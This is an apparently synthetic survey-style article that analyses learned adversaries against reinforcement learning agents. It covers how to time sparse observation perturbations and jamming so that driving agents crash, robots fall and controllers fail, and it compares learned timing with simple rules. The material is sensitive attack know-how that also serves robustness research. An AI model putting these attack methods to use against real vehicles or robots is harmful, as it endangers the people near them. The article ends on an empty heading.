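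So the attacker needs to obtain that reward at every training step. How hard this is is disputed. He and colleagues argue that an attacker can typically observe the victim's states, actions and rewards, and they call this setup common and easily satisfied in the real world. That is reasonable for a video game, since the score is on the screen. But a car on the road does not need to compute the reward that its designers used in training. The attacker would have to know or guess the formula, then measure the car's speed, heading and position on the track. Guessing the formula would again require domain knowledge.

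Even the negative of the agent's true reward may be the wrong signal for training an adversary. Fan and colleagues trained a driving agent that earns up to 1 point per step for speed and loses 1 point for a collision. They rewarded their adversary only for collisions because, with the negative of the agent's reward, it might learn to slow the car down instead of making it crash. This worry is plausible, since the collision penalty equals the reward for only one step at full speed. But a crash also ends the episode, so an adversary trained on the negative reward would also benefit from the agent's loss of all later speed rewards. Fan and colleagues did not test the two rewards against each other. Their choice still shows that an attacker who wants a particular kind of failure has to specify it in the adversary's reward, which takes some knowledge of the task.

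The adversary also needs practice. The prediction model for the critical point attack learned from the victim's own training, which an attacker could in principle record without interfering. The antagonist learns from the consequences of its attacks, so its 8 million frames have to come from episodes in which it attacks. Outside a simulator, this would mean thousands of falls or lost games, with someone resetting the system after each, so a realistic attacker needs a copy of the victim and a simulator of its task. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses less practice. It first trains a "deceptive policy", which the perturbed victim should then imitate, and reports 1 million training steps per Atari game and only 1,000 per MuJoCo task. These figures are for a different method, but they suggest that an adversary can learn from fewer than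 8 million frames.

Finally, the attacker must be able to overwrite the victim's observations. Crafting perturbations as Sun and colleagues do also requires the victim's gradients, so the complete attack is white-box. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) call access to policy weights an optimistic assumption. They attacked teams of agents with access to only the observations and, in a stricter setting, with no access at all. They report that their attacks worked across 22 environments.

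An attacker can therefore get by without understanding the task, but not without running it many times.

### From a target action to a perturbed observation

When the antagonist decides to attack, the crafting method of Carlini and Wagner has to turn the target action into a perturbation. Sun and colleagues look for a $\delta_t$ such that

$$\arg\max_i F'(s_t+\delta_t)_i=a'_t,$$

where $F'$ is the victim's network and $F'(\cdot)_i$ is the probability it gives to action i. For Pong this is clear: the perturbation has to make one of six joystick actions the most probable.

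The formula makes no sense as written for the MuJoCo victims. The victim in Inverted Pendulum outputs a single force, which is always the largest because there are no others, so the condition holds whatever the force is. Walker2d has six joints, and the formula would pick out the joint with the largest force, which isn't an action. Sun and colleagues don't explain what they did instead, although four of their six antagonist experiments depend on it.

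An obvious replacement is to bring the victim's output close to the target. If $\mu(s)$ is the vector of forces that the victim's network proposes, the attacker can solve

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_p+c\,\|\mu(s+\delta)-a'\|^2 .$$

The attacker then has to decide how close to the target counts as a success. A PPO victim may also add random noise to its forces, and then even a perfect perturbation hits the target only on average.

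Results from driving suggest that perturbing observations can control an agent's action well enough when the action is continuous, at least if the agent has only one. Fan and colleagues compared their attack, which perturbs observations to change a car's acceleration, with an idealised version that sets the acceleration directly. Across four victims and two methods of crafting perturbations, the collision rate was 0 to 12 percentage points lower with perturbed observations than with the idealised version. They note that crafting doesn't always succeed, so the adversary sometimes has to attack again.

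This is hard to reconcile with the 100% success rate for which Sun and colleagues chose Carlini and Wagner's method. The method doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, and the size needed depends a lot on the target. In one of Carlini and Wagner's tests on handwritten digits, the average L2 size was 1.94 for the easiest wrong digit and 6.03 for the hardest. The antagonist's reward doesn't depend on this size, so training doesn't discourage it from choosing an action that only a large perturbation can cause. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also trains an adversarial policy and then perturbs observations, but it adds a penalty that favours target actions that are easier to achieve in the second step.

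Sun and colleagues report neither a limit ε on the size of the perturbations nor the sizes that resulted. This omission matters most for the robots. Without a limit, a perturbation could replace an upright robot's readings with those of a robot tipping over. A good policy would respond by pushing the other way, and the robot would fall even though the policy's response was correct for the readings it received. A low step count shows that the network is fragile only if the perturbations were small, and no one outside the research group can check whether this attack's perturbations were.

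The paper is also unclear about whether training includes crafting the perturbations. In the text, the attacker performs $a'$ in the environment, but in the pseudocode the victim responds to the perturbed observation. If crafting always works, the two are equivalent, and executing $a'$ directly in the simulator saves a great deal of computation, since Carlini and Wagner's own tests used 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps for one image. If crafting sometimes fails, an antagonist trained by executing $a'$ directly learns to rely on actions that it can't make the victim take. The computation would also be a problem in a live attack, because a simulator can pause while the search runs but a real robot with a 4-millisecond control step can't.

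### Why the number of attacks left matters

The antagonist's policy takes the state as input, but not the number of attacks left. We can use standard dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its last step, to find out when this number matters. The argument that follows is not from Sun and colleagues.

Let W(s, b) be the lowest expected return to which an attacker with b attacks left can reduce the victim from state s onwards. Assume that every attack causes exactly its target action, and let s include the time step. With no attacks left, W(s, 0) is simply the victim's value function. With at least one left, the attacker compares two options:

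$$W(s,b)=\min\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,W(s',b)\big],\ \ \min_{a'}\big[r(s,a')+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,W(s',b-1)\big]\Big\}.$$

The first option leaves the victim alone, so b stays the same. The second forces the most harmful action, and b falls by one. W is zero at the end of the episode, so the attacker can compute its earlier values by working backward from there.

To see what makes an attack worthwhile, write $G_b(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,W(s',b)$ for the return that follows action a if the attacker keeps all b attacks. Forcing $a'$ is better than waiting when

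$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,G_b(s,a)-G_b(s,a')\ >\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[W(s',b-1)-W(s',b)\big],$$

where $s'$ on the right is the state that follows $a'$. The left side is the damage the attack would do if it were free. The right side is the damage that the same attack could have added later. An ideal attacker thus does use a threshold, but the threshold changes with the state and with the number of attacks left, whereas the β of the strategically-timed attack is one constant for the whole episode.

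In an example with made-up numbers, an attack now would lower the victim's score by 2 points. The attacker will have exactly one more opportunity, when an attack would lower the score by either 5 points or 1, with equal chance, for an average of 3.

| Attacks left | Expected damage if it attacks now | Expected damage if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 |

The attacker should wait if it has one attack left but attack now if it has two, because it could use only one of the two later. If the victim would earn 10 points undisturbed, W is 7 with one attack left and 5 with two.

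A policy that sees only the state can't do both. This reduces the damage only if the same antagonist reaches the same state with different numbers of attacks left, which can happen even when a separate antagonist is trained for each N. Suppose N is 2, and in half of all episodes the antagonist gets an earlier chance to do 10 points of damage, which it rightly takes. It then reaches the state in the example with one attack left in half of the episodes and with two in the other half. An antagonist that knew how many attacks it had left would do 3 more points of damage in the first case and 5 in the second, an average of 4. One that always attacks in that state would do 2 and 5, an average of 3.5, and one that always waits would do 3 in both cases. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an antagonist that attacks with probability q does 3 + q/2 on average, which is highest when it always attacks.

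With N = 1, the antagonist needs no information beyond the state, because it has exactly one attack left whenever its decision has any effect. Learning may still be harder than necessary, because PPO's estimate of the expected return for a state mixes episodes in which the attack is still available with episodes in which it isn't.

An antagonist could also learn to infer the number from the state. A robot that has just received a wrong command may be off balance, and the score on a Pong screen shows how many points the victim has lost. These signs are less reliable when the victim recovers fully or sometimes makes mistakes of its own.

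The antagonist needed only one attack step on Hopper, but more on the other five tasks that Sun and colleagues tested. On those five, an antagonist that knew its remaining budget might have needed fewer steps than they report. HalfCheetah, with the largest budget, has the most room for a reduction, but this argument doesn't show whether there would be one or how large it would be.

Theory supports adding the number, and doing so takes little extra computation. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that must never exceed a budget, such as a car that can't use more fuel than its tank holds. They prove that a policy which ignores how much it has already spent can be arbitrarily far from the best one, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. Such a policy must either hold back too much or risk overspending. The counter in Sun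 and colleagues' loop rules out overspending, so there the harm comes from using attacks too early or too late. McMahan and Zhu also prove that adding the amount spent so far to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process. Solving the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The difficulty is that amounts of many different sizes can add up to a huge number of totals. When each attack uses one unit of a budget of N, the total can take only N + 1 values, so a budget of five makes the problem at most six times as large.

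A similar comparison between acting and waiting appears outside adversarial attacks. *Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that is penalized for every action, such as an investor who pays a fee for each trade. The method trains one policy to propose an action and another to decide whether to carry it out, and an extension covers agents that may act at most k times. Several later adversaries also take the number of remaining attacks as an input. They include Fan and colleagues' adversary for driving, the attack policy in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and the model in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) that chooses when a team member should malfunction during training.

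## How have later adversaries learned the timing, and does learning beat simple rules?

A small attack-step budget leaves an adversary with little useful training data. Most later adversaries keep the antagonist's basic design but deal with this shortage in different ways. Few of the experiments on them compare the learned timing with a schedule that needs no training.

### Separate policies for the switch and the target

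Fan and colleagues describe one early remedy, the decoupled adversarial policy of Mo, Tang and colleagues (2022). It uses a switch policy to decide whether to attack and a separate lure policy to choose the target action. The split probably helps because the switch policy can learn from the consequences of both waiting and attacking, while a target action has consequences only at steps where the switch was on. Mo's group kept the antagonist's reward, and clipped and padded the recorded episodes to reduce the influence of steps without an attack.

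Their adversary looks up each perturbation in a database instead of computing a new one for every attack. The database holds universal perturbations, which work on many observations and are meant to produce the target action every time. This makes training less noisy, because a well-timed attack never fails due to an ineffective perturbation. Fan and colleagues argue that such a database would be hard to build for driving, where the actions are continuous and the states are complex.

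In the same year, Li, Pan and Cambria proposed Deep-Attack, which trains the adversary to account for the long-term effects of an attack. They also tested how well the attack transfers and how it performs under adversarial training, in which the victim trains on perturbed observations. They evaluated it with a new metric. When a metric combines damage with the number of attack steps, the weight given to each can change which attack scores higher. The driving studies have this problem too.

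### Three attacks in a left turn

Fan and colleagues attacked driving agents in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The victim must turn left across traffic at a junction without lights. It observes its own speed and direction, along with the positions and movements of the six nearest cars, and outputs an acceleration. An episode lasts at most 30 steps.

The adversary receives the victim's observation, the number of attacks left, and the action the victim is about to take. It can use that action to estimate how much an attack would change. For example, forcing a car to brake when it is already braking would waste an attack.

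Fan and colleagues end each training episode as soon as the adversary has used its last attack. They call this trajectory clipping, and it removes the steps at which the adversary's outputs can no longer have any effect. But it also seems to change what the adversary learns. The adversary is rewarded only for a collision, so if its last attack causes a crash two steps later, the episode has already ended and it gets no reward. It therefore has an incentive to keep one attack unused.

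This may explain why the collision rate rose from 86% to 94% when the researchers raised the cap from five attacks to ten, even though the adversary still used only about three on average (between 2.6 and 3.6). The researchers attribute the rise to better exploration under the looser cap.

The next table gives collision rates over 100 test episodes, with the average number of attacks in brackets. All perturbations come from the fast gradient sign method. SAC and TD3 are standard algorithms for continuous actions, and FNI-RL is designed for safer driving.

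| Victim | No attack | Random target, every step | Learned target, every step | Learned target and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 46% (25.8) | 98% (17.4) | 96% (2.5) |
| SAC | 0% | 47% (24.6) | 94% (20.1) | 88% (2.7) |
| TD3 | 20% | 76% (22.2) | 100% (17.4) | 94% (2.0) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 49% (23.9) | 100% (16.7) | 94% (2.8) |

The attacks in the two middle columns both happen at every step, so comparing them shows the effect of learning the target action. Averaged over the four victims, learning it raises the collision rate from about 55% to 98%. In the last column, the adversary skips most of those attacks and still causes a crash 93% of the time. But it may not have needed to learn which attacks to skip. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether three attacks at random moments, with the same learned target actions, would also cause many crashes. Their "random attack" happens at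 every step and randomises only the target action.

They put the share of steps attacked at about 10%, or three out of 30. But a crash ends the episode, and the attack that perturbs every step lasted only about 18 steps. If the sparse attack causes crashes about as early, it perturbs closer to 14% of the steps.

The sparse attack was more effective in heavier traffic, where it caused collisions in 88% to 98% of episodes, depending on the victim and the way of crafting perturbations. In lighter traffic, the range was 64% to 84%, and the PPO victim crashed in 32% of episodes without any attack. Attacking less often also reduced the collision rate more in lighter traffic. Against FNI-RL, the sparse attack caused collisions in 64% and 66% of episodes with the two crafting methods, compared with 80% and 78% when attacking at every step. With fewer cars to hit, the adversary has fewer good moments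 to attack, so missing one matters more.

To compare attacks with a single number, Fan and colleagues define attack efficiency as

$$\text{AE}=\text{CR}\cdot e^{-0.05\,\bar n},$$

where CR is the collision rate and $\bar n$ the average number of attacks. Each extra attack lowers the score by about 5%, so 15 extra attacks cut it roughly in half. They report an average improvement of 160% over attacking at every step, but the scores in their own table give an average of about 120%. Either figure depends on the constant 0.05, which they chose. If attacks cost nothing, attacking at every step would win in six of the eight comparisons.

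One of the other two comparisons suggests that training doesn't always find a good policy. Against the SAC victim, with perturbations from projected gradient descent (a repeated, small-step version of the fast gradient sign method), the sparse attack reached 98% and the attack at every step only 79%. In principle, an adversary that attacks at every step could match the sparse one by targeting the victim's own intended action whenever the sparse one wouldn't attack.

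Fan and colleagues also describe the attack as black-box, because the adversary sees only observations and actions. But both of their methods for crafting perturbations need gradients, so the attacker still needs the victim's network or a substitute for it.

### When a tight cap leaves too little to learn from

Like the antagonist, an untrained driving adversary can easily waste a small budget early in the episode. If it is rewarded only for collisions, most episodes early in training then give it no reward to learn from. Fan, Lei and Chang (*Sharpening the Spear*, 2025) try to solve this by starting from attacks that already worked.

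They first train several adversaries with the earlier method and record their attacks. They keep only successful episodes and discard many of the steps without an attack, which would otherwise dominate the data. They then train a model, which they call the expert, to imitate the remaining 250,000 decisions. The expert is an average over five networks, each with three specialised parts and a router that weights them by situation.

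The new adversary then trains with PPO, but its objective includes a penalty for departing from the expert:

$$\text{PPO objective}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{adv}\,\|\,\pi_e\big).$$

Here $\pi_{adv}$ is the adversary's policy, $\pi_e$ is the expert's, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, with zero meaning they are identical. The adversary therefore starts near attacks that have worked before and doesn't have to discover them by chance.

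A fixed β would eventually hold the adversary back. At the policy that causes the most collisions, no small change improves the collision rate, but the penalty still pulls towards the imperfect expert, so training settles somewhere between the two. The researchers therefore reduce β as the adversary improves, which they call annealing:

$$\beta=\eta\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_i (R^*-R_i)\right)^{k}.$$

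Here $R_i$ is the adversary's return in one of K recent episodes, $R^*$ is the best possible return, and η and k are constants. The return is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so the bracketed term is the share of recent episodes in which the attack failed. If k is 2, β is 0.64η when 80% of attacks fail and 0.04η when 20% fail.

The formula compares the adversary with perfect performance and does not include the expert's performance. An adversary stuck at a 56% collision rate therefore keeps a substantial penalty, even if the expert does much worse and the penalty is partly why the adversary has stopped improving.

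The main test allows four attacks per episode with ε = 0.05. It uses the left turn and a second task, in which the victim merges onto a main road from a slip road. Against a PPO victim, the expert alone caused collisions in 51% of left turns but only 16% of merges. The next table gives the mean and standard deviation of collision rates over five training runs for adversaries trained with and without the expert's guidance.

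| Victim | Left turn, unguided | Left turn, guided | Merge, unguided | Merge, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.7 ± 9.7% | 63.7 ± 10.3% | 82.5 ± 0.6% | 82.5 ± 3.1% |
| SAC | 72.3 ± 12.9% | 81.2 ± 3.9% | 69.8 ± 4.0% | 70.3 ± 2.5% |
| TD3 | 39.2 ± 22.9% | 80.5 ± 0.6% | 65.5 ± 3.3% | 56.0 ± 5.9% |

Both kinds of adversary used between 2.5 and 3.3 attacks on average. The researchers report an improvement of over 10% in the collision rate, consistent with the rise from 64% to 72% over all six cases in their table. But more than four-fifths of that gain comes from a single case, the left turn against TD3. In the merging task, guidance made no difference for two victims and lowered the collision rate for the third by almost ten percentage points.

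This is roughly what you would expect if guidance is only as useful as the expert. On the left turn, where the expert had some skill, guidance raised the average collision rate from 55% to 75%. It also made training much more reliable against SAC and TD3. Without guidance, the results against TD3 varied so much between runs that an attacker who trained only one adversary could easily have concluded that the victim was fairly safe.

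The comparison doesn't count the training of the adversaries that produced the recorded attacks. It also can't show that learned timing beats a simple rule, because every competing method is a learned adversary. Two of them use the same expert in different ways, and the third is the unguided version.

### Jamming, where timing is the only choice

In all these attacks, the adversary chooses both the moment and the target action, so the effects of the two choices are hard to separate. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary that can choose only the timing. The adversary jams the radio channel between a controller and a machine, and the machine keeps applying the last command it received until the jamming stops. Jamming isn't strictly an observation perturbation, because it leaves the controller's observations untouched. But it is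 the cleanest available test of learned timing, because the adversary has no target action to choose and no perturbation to craft.

The experiments use three simulated systems: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart (cart-pole), and a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. Time runs in ticks of 0.05 seconds for the pendulum and 0.04 seconds for the others. Each system has four controllers. One is a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller that updates its command every tick. The other three learned through reinforcement learning to choose each command and how long to wait before the next, so they update less often.

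The adversary is a DQN agent. At each decision it either lets the next update through or jams for one to eight ticks. It gains 1 point if the system moves further from balance and loses 1 if it doesn't. It also gets a bonus that grows with the distance from balance, a penalty that grows with its recent jamming, and 100 points for a crash.

Haroon and colleagues compare it with two rules. Periodic jamming blocks four ticks at every other decision, whatever the system is doing. Greedy jamming predicts one tick ahead and jams for eight ticks whenever the prediction shows the system moving further from balance.

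The learned adversary crashed every controller in every episode. On the pendulum and the cart-pole, greedy and periodic jamming also crashed all six controllers trained by reinforcement learning every time. Both rules were less reliable against LQR, the one controller that isn't trained that way. Greedy jamming failed to crash it in 42% of quadrotor episodes, 13% of pendulum episodes and 5% of cart-pole episodes. Periodic jamming failed in 97% of pendulum episodes and in every cart-pole episode.

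The important measure against the trained controllers is therefore how much jamming it takes to cause a crash. The table gives the average jamming time in seconds, counting only episodes that ended in a crash. An asterisk marks an attack that the researchers report as failing in some episodes.

| System | Average time between updates | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.050 s (LQR) | 1.40* | 1.08* | 1.14 |
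| Pendulum | 0.276 s | 1.55 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Pendulum | 0.398 s | 1.99 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Pendulum | 0.382 s | 2.57 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Cart-pole | 0.040 s (LQR) | no crashes | 0.89* | 0.88 |
| Cart-pole | 0.087 s | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Cart-pole | 0.201 s | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Cart-pole | 0.316 s | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Quadrotor | 0.040 s (LQR) | 1.99 | 2.07* | 0.76 |
| Quadrotor | 0.108 s | 0.60 | 1.56 | 1.07 |
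| Quadrotor | 0.206 s | 0.64 | 1.85 | 1.24 |
| Quadrotor | 0.257 s | 0.92 | 1.83 | 0.65 |

On the pendulum, the learned adversary needed no less jamming than the greedy rule. On the cart-pole, it needed the least jamming in every row of the results, though its lead was sometimes tiny. The cart-pole controller with an update interval of 0.201 seconds failed to keep the pole balanced in 31% of episodes even without jamming. The gain was clearest on the quadrotor with LQR, where the learned adversary needed little more than a third of the jamming time of either rule.

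But on two of the quadrotor's trained controllers, the periodic rule needed far less jamming than the learned adversary, whose results also varied widely between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.87 and 0.75 seconds. Haroon and colleagues say the periodic rule did better because its fixed bursts happened to line up with the controllers' update times, and because the learned adversary's reward encouraged it to keep jamming near balance, where any small drift earned a point. They call an adversary "strategic" only if it needs less jamming than both rules and its variation between training runs is small compared with its lead. The learned adversary meets that standard in four of the twelve cases.

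### Jamming from the first moment

An even simpler schedule is to jam continuously from the first tick. Haroon and colleagues tested this against the LQR controllers and found that the shortest block that crashed at least 95% of episodes was 30 ticks on both the pendulum and the cart-pole. The learned adversary needed 34 and 35 ticks to reach the same mark, so learning the timing did not reduce the amount of jamming needed on these two systems. The adversary had learned almost the same schedule, since it began on the first tick of every episode and jammed in one block.

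On the quadrotor, a block of 80 ticks, the longest the researchers tried, crashed only 91% of episodes. The learned adversary reached the 95% mark with 31 ticks. It typically waited one tick and then split its jamming into an average of 1.79 blocks. Haroon and colleagues believe a more complicated schedule is worthwhile here because the quadrotor can fail in several ways, by tilting too far, drifting sideways or changing height.

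Their mathematics shows why there may be so little to learn in the simpler systems. Let V measure the squared distance from balance, with suitable weights for angles, positions and speeds. It starts at $V_0$, and the system can't crash until it reaches $V_{crit}$. Let G be the largest factor by which one jammed tick can increase the distance. After N jammed ticks, V is at most $V_0G^{2N}$, because V is a squared distance. Whenever an update gets through, a good controller brings V down again. A crash is therefore possible only if $V_0G^{2N}\ge V_{crit}$, which means

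$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(V_{crit}/V_0)}{2\log G}.$$

Pauses in jamming can only lower the limit on V, so for a fixed number of jammed ticks, the limit is highest when those ticks are consecutive. If a system behaves like this formula, the attacker only has to decide when to start.

The formula gives minimums of 9 ticks for the pendulum, 3 for the cart-pole and 5 for the quadrotor, far below what the attacks needed. Part of the gap is expected, because the formula assumes the most favourable starting direction, while the experiments required attacks to succeed from 95% of typical starts. The formula also treats the dynamics as linear. A single block maximises this limit, but it was not the best real attack on the quadrotor.

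Imperfect information did little harm to the learned adversary. Haroon and colleagues retrained it on one quadrotor controller with noisy observations, and again without speed information. It still crashed the quadrotor in every episode with 0.47 to 0.68 seconds of jamming, compared with 0.92 seconds for periodic jamming. The lowest figure came with moderate noise, while clean observations gave 0.65 seconds. Noise adds no information, so this difference probably reflects chance variation between training runs. With only three runs per condition, small differences in these results are weak evidence.

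### Caps, penalties and durations

The antagonist and the driving adversaries have a hard cap on their attacks, while the jamming adversary receives a penalty for jamming and also learns how long each burst should last.

A hard cap guarantees that the attacker stays within its budget and makes attack methods easy to compare, since they can be given exactly the same budget. But the adversary learns only indirectly not to waste attacks, when a better opportunity comes along and it has none left. It also needs the number of remaining attacks as an input, as the budget-aware recursion showed.

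Suppose a penalty immediately deducts w points from the adversary's reward for every attack, with no cap on attacks and no other link between them. The adversary should then attack whenever the extra damage, including later effects, exceeds w. That threshold doesn't depend on how many attacks it has already made, so it doesn't need a counter. But the attacker can't directly control the number of attacks and has to find a suitable w by trial and error. Haroon and colleagues trained adversaries at seven penalty weights between 0.01 and 10. On the pendulum, the adversary jammed almost continuously across that range, because continuous jamming was also the way to cause a crash with the lowest total penalty.

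The adversary's other rewards also have to be on a scale comparable to its penalty for jamming. The trained controllers lost 1,000 points for a crash. When the adversary gained the same amount for causing one, the jamming penalty hardly affected learning, so the researchers reduced the bonus to 100.

Choosing a duration mainly helps with exploration. Suppose a crash takes 20 jammed ticks in a row. An untrained adversary that tosses a coin at each tick to decide whether to jam has about a one-in-a-million chance of jamming the next 20. If it instead draws a duration between zero and eight ticks at random, and draws again when each burst ends, it has a better than even chance of reaching 20 before it draws a zero. However, it can't stop partway through a burst if the situation changes. A learned duration also makes sense only where attacks work best in runs, as they do for jamming. It would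 help less in Pong, where attacking at two or three well-chosen moments is enough.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* limits the adversary to a set number of attack runs per episode, each of fixed length. Each run begins with an initial attack and continues with attacks on other members of the team. A Transformer (a type of neural network for sequences) helps predict how much starting a run at each of the next 20 steps would reduce the team's Q-values over the whole run. The adversary is most likely to start at the steps with the largest predicted reductions. This method is closer to the critical point attack's planning than to the antagonist's trial and error, but it doesn't require a hand-written formula for danger.

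Sparse attacks have also been used against robot arms. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attack models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A separate "attack leader" model breaks a long-term goal, such as bringing a tool too close to a person, into a target for each video frame. The attack caused safety violations in 50% to 67% of attempts, depending on the type of violation. The researchers also demonstrate sparse and adaptive versions that don't perturb every frame. These success rates are for the whole attack, so they don't measure how much good timing contributes.

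### Which comparisons test the timing?

A fair test of learned timing would vary only the timing. The simple rule and the learned adversary would use the same perturbation method, target actions and number of attacks, and the rule's designer would have the same access to the victim and its simulator as the learned adversary. The next table applies this standard to the main experiments.

| Attack | Simple timing it was compared with | Same perturbations and targets? | Same number of attacks? | Same knowledge? |
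|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist, Atari | Preference gap, critical point | No, targets differ | No, compares the steps needed | No |
| Antagonist, MuJoCo | None | – | – | – |
| Low-frequency driving attack | Every step | Same methods for both | No, about 2.5 against 18 | Yes |
| Expert-guided driving attack | None, all rivals are learned | – | – | – |
| Learned jamming | Periodic, greedy, one block from the start | Yes | No, compares the jamming needed | Partly |

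None of them includes random timing as a control. Wolfpack does compare its planned steps with randomly chosen ones, but it attacks whole teams, and its planner differs from the adversaries in the table.

Even the jamming study doesn't compare the attacks on quite equal terms. The greedy rule uses a model of how the system moves, which the learned adversary doesn't need when it attacks. But the learned adversary was trained against each controller separately, while periodic jamming used the same burst pattern for all twelve. Someone with access to the simulator could try a few dozen burst lengths and gaps for each controller and keep the best. Since the untuned pattern already beat the learned adversary on two quadrotor controllers, a tuned one might beat it on more.

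How strong random timing would be depends mostly on how rare the decisive moments are. Suppose that five steps in an episode are decisive and the attacker picks three steps at random. In an episode of 20 steps, about the length of the driving episodes that end in a crash, at least one attack falls on a decisive step 60% of the time. In an episode of 400 steps, like those in TORCS, the figure is about 4%. (The five decisive steps are an assumption.)

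A single attack may be enough to cause a crash, at least against some drivers. When Fan and colleagues let their adversary set the car's acceleration directly, it crashed the PPO driver in every episode with an average of only 1.6 attacks. So in the left-turn task, attacks at random times could plausibly produce much of the 93% collision rate. This would be easy to test by keeping the trained adversary's target actions, choosing the attack steps at random, and counting the collisions again.

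## How do learned adversaries choose the content of a perturbation?

The antagonist and the driving adversaries choose a target action and leave the perturbation to a separate crafting method. Other researchers have studied which perturbations do the most damage over a whole episode when an attacker may change each observation by at most ε. Most of their attacks may perturb every observation, so their results can't be compared with those of attacks limited to two or three attack steps.

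### The best attack on a fixed victim

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with an added set B(s), for each state s, of the false states that the adversary may show the victim. Usually B(s) contains every state within ε of s. The adversary picks a member of B(s), the victim acts on it, and the environment responds from the true state s.

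If the victim's policy π stays fixed, the lowest expected return that an adversary can achieve from state s satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\tilde s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big].$$

This resembles the budget-aware recursion for the antagonist, but it doesn't track how many attacks remain, because attacks are unlimited. The adversary can also force only actions that some permitted observation would cause. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the right-hand side repeatedly, from any starting guess, converges to the true values. There is therefore an optimal adversary that is deterministic and needs only the current state.

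In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is best without an attack gets no reward once the adversary shows it the wrong states. The attack doesn't reduce the reward of a policy that acts at random, because that policy ignores what it observes. Zhang and colleagues also prove that when the adversary responds optimally to each policy, the defender may have no policy that is best in every state.

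They do bound the damage. The loss in expected return is at most a constant α times the largest change that a permitted perturbation can cause in the victim's action probabilities (measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1). The constant is

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R| .$$

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800, but the expected returns of two policies can differ by at most 200. So the bound is informative only if every permitted perturbation changes the action probabilities by less than about 1%.

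The bound also suggests attacking with whichever perturbation changes the victim's action distribution the most. Zhang and colleagues compared this "maximal action difference" attack with Robust Sarsa, which first learns the fixed victim's Q-values from its behaviour and then looks for the perturbation that causes the action with the lowest Q-value. Robust Sarsa did more harm on both Walker2d and Hopper, so the biggest change in behaviour is not always the most harmful. A PPO agent on Walker2d, with ε = 0.05, scored 4,620 without an attack, 4,469 under maximal action difference and 914 under Robust Sarsa. On Hopper, with ε = 0.075, the scores were 3,168, 1,505 and 779.

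### The worst action now and the worst action overall

Even the action with the lowest Q-value can be the wrong target. A Q-value estimates the return if the victim follows its own policy from the next step on, but an attacker who can perturb every observation will interfere again. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) calls attacks that ignore this "myopic". These attacks keep the victim from its best action at the current step, while the strongest adversary may lead it towards a trap several steps away.

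Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction with three exits (the returns are made up).

| Exit the attacker forces | Return if the robot is then left alone | Return if the attacker can perturb again |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 10 | 9 |
| Dead end | 6 | 5 |
| Corridor past the stairs | 8 | −20 |

The dead end has the lowest Q-value, 6, so a myopic attacker sends the robot there. The corridor past the stairs has a higher Q-value because the robot normally avoids the stairs, but an attacker who can also perturb the next observation can push the robot down them.

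When only one attack is left, the middle column is the right one to use, and the action with the lowest Q-value is the best target. Planning the content of an attack therefore helps only if more attacks can follow. The antagonist on Hopper attacked once per episode, so with accurate Q-values it could have picked the best target action without any training and would have had to learn only when to attack.

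### When the adversary's action is a whole image

Since an optimal adversary exists, the direct approach is to train one by reinforcement learning to output the false observation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) introduced this method, which later work calls SA-RL. The adversary has to output 11 numbers on Hopper and 28,224 on an Atari game with the usual input.

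Whether the method works depends on that difference. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports a rerun of SA-RL that cut a PPO agent's return on Hopper from 3,167 to 636. On Atari, SA-RL had almost no effect, lowering a DQN agent's Pong score from 21 to 20 and an A2C agent's Breakout score from 356 to 353.

The likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs some trials to go better than others. An untrained adversary outputs nearly random noise, and random noise within the same limits left the Pong score at 21 and the Breakout score at 355. Almost every early trial therefore gives the adversary the same reward, leaving it nothing to learn from. On Hopper, random noise within the limit already lowered the return to 2,101, so some perturbations must have done noticeably more harm than others.

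### Training through the victim

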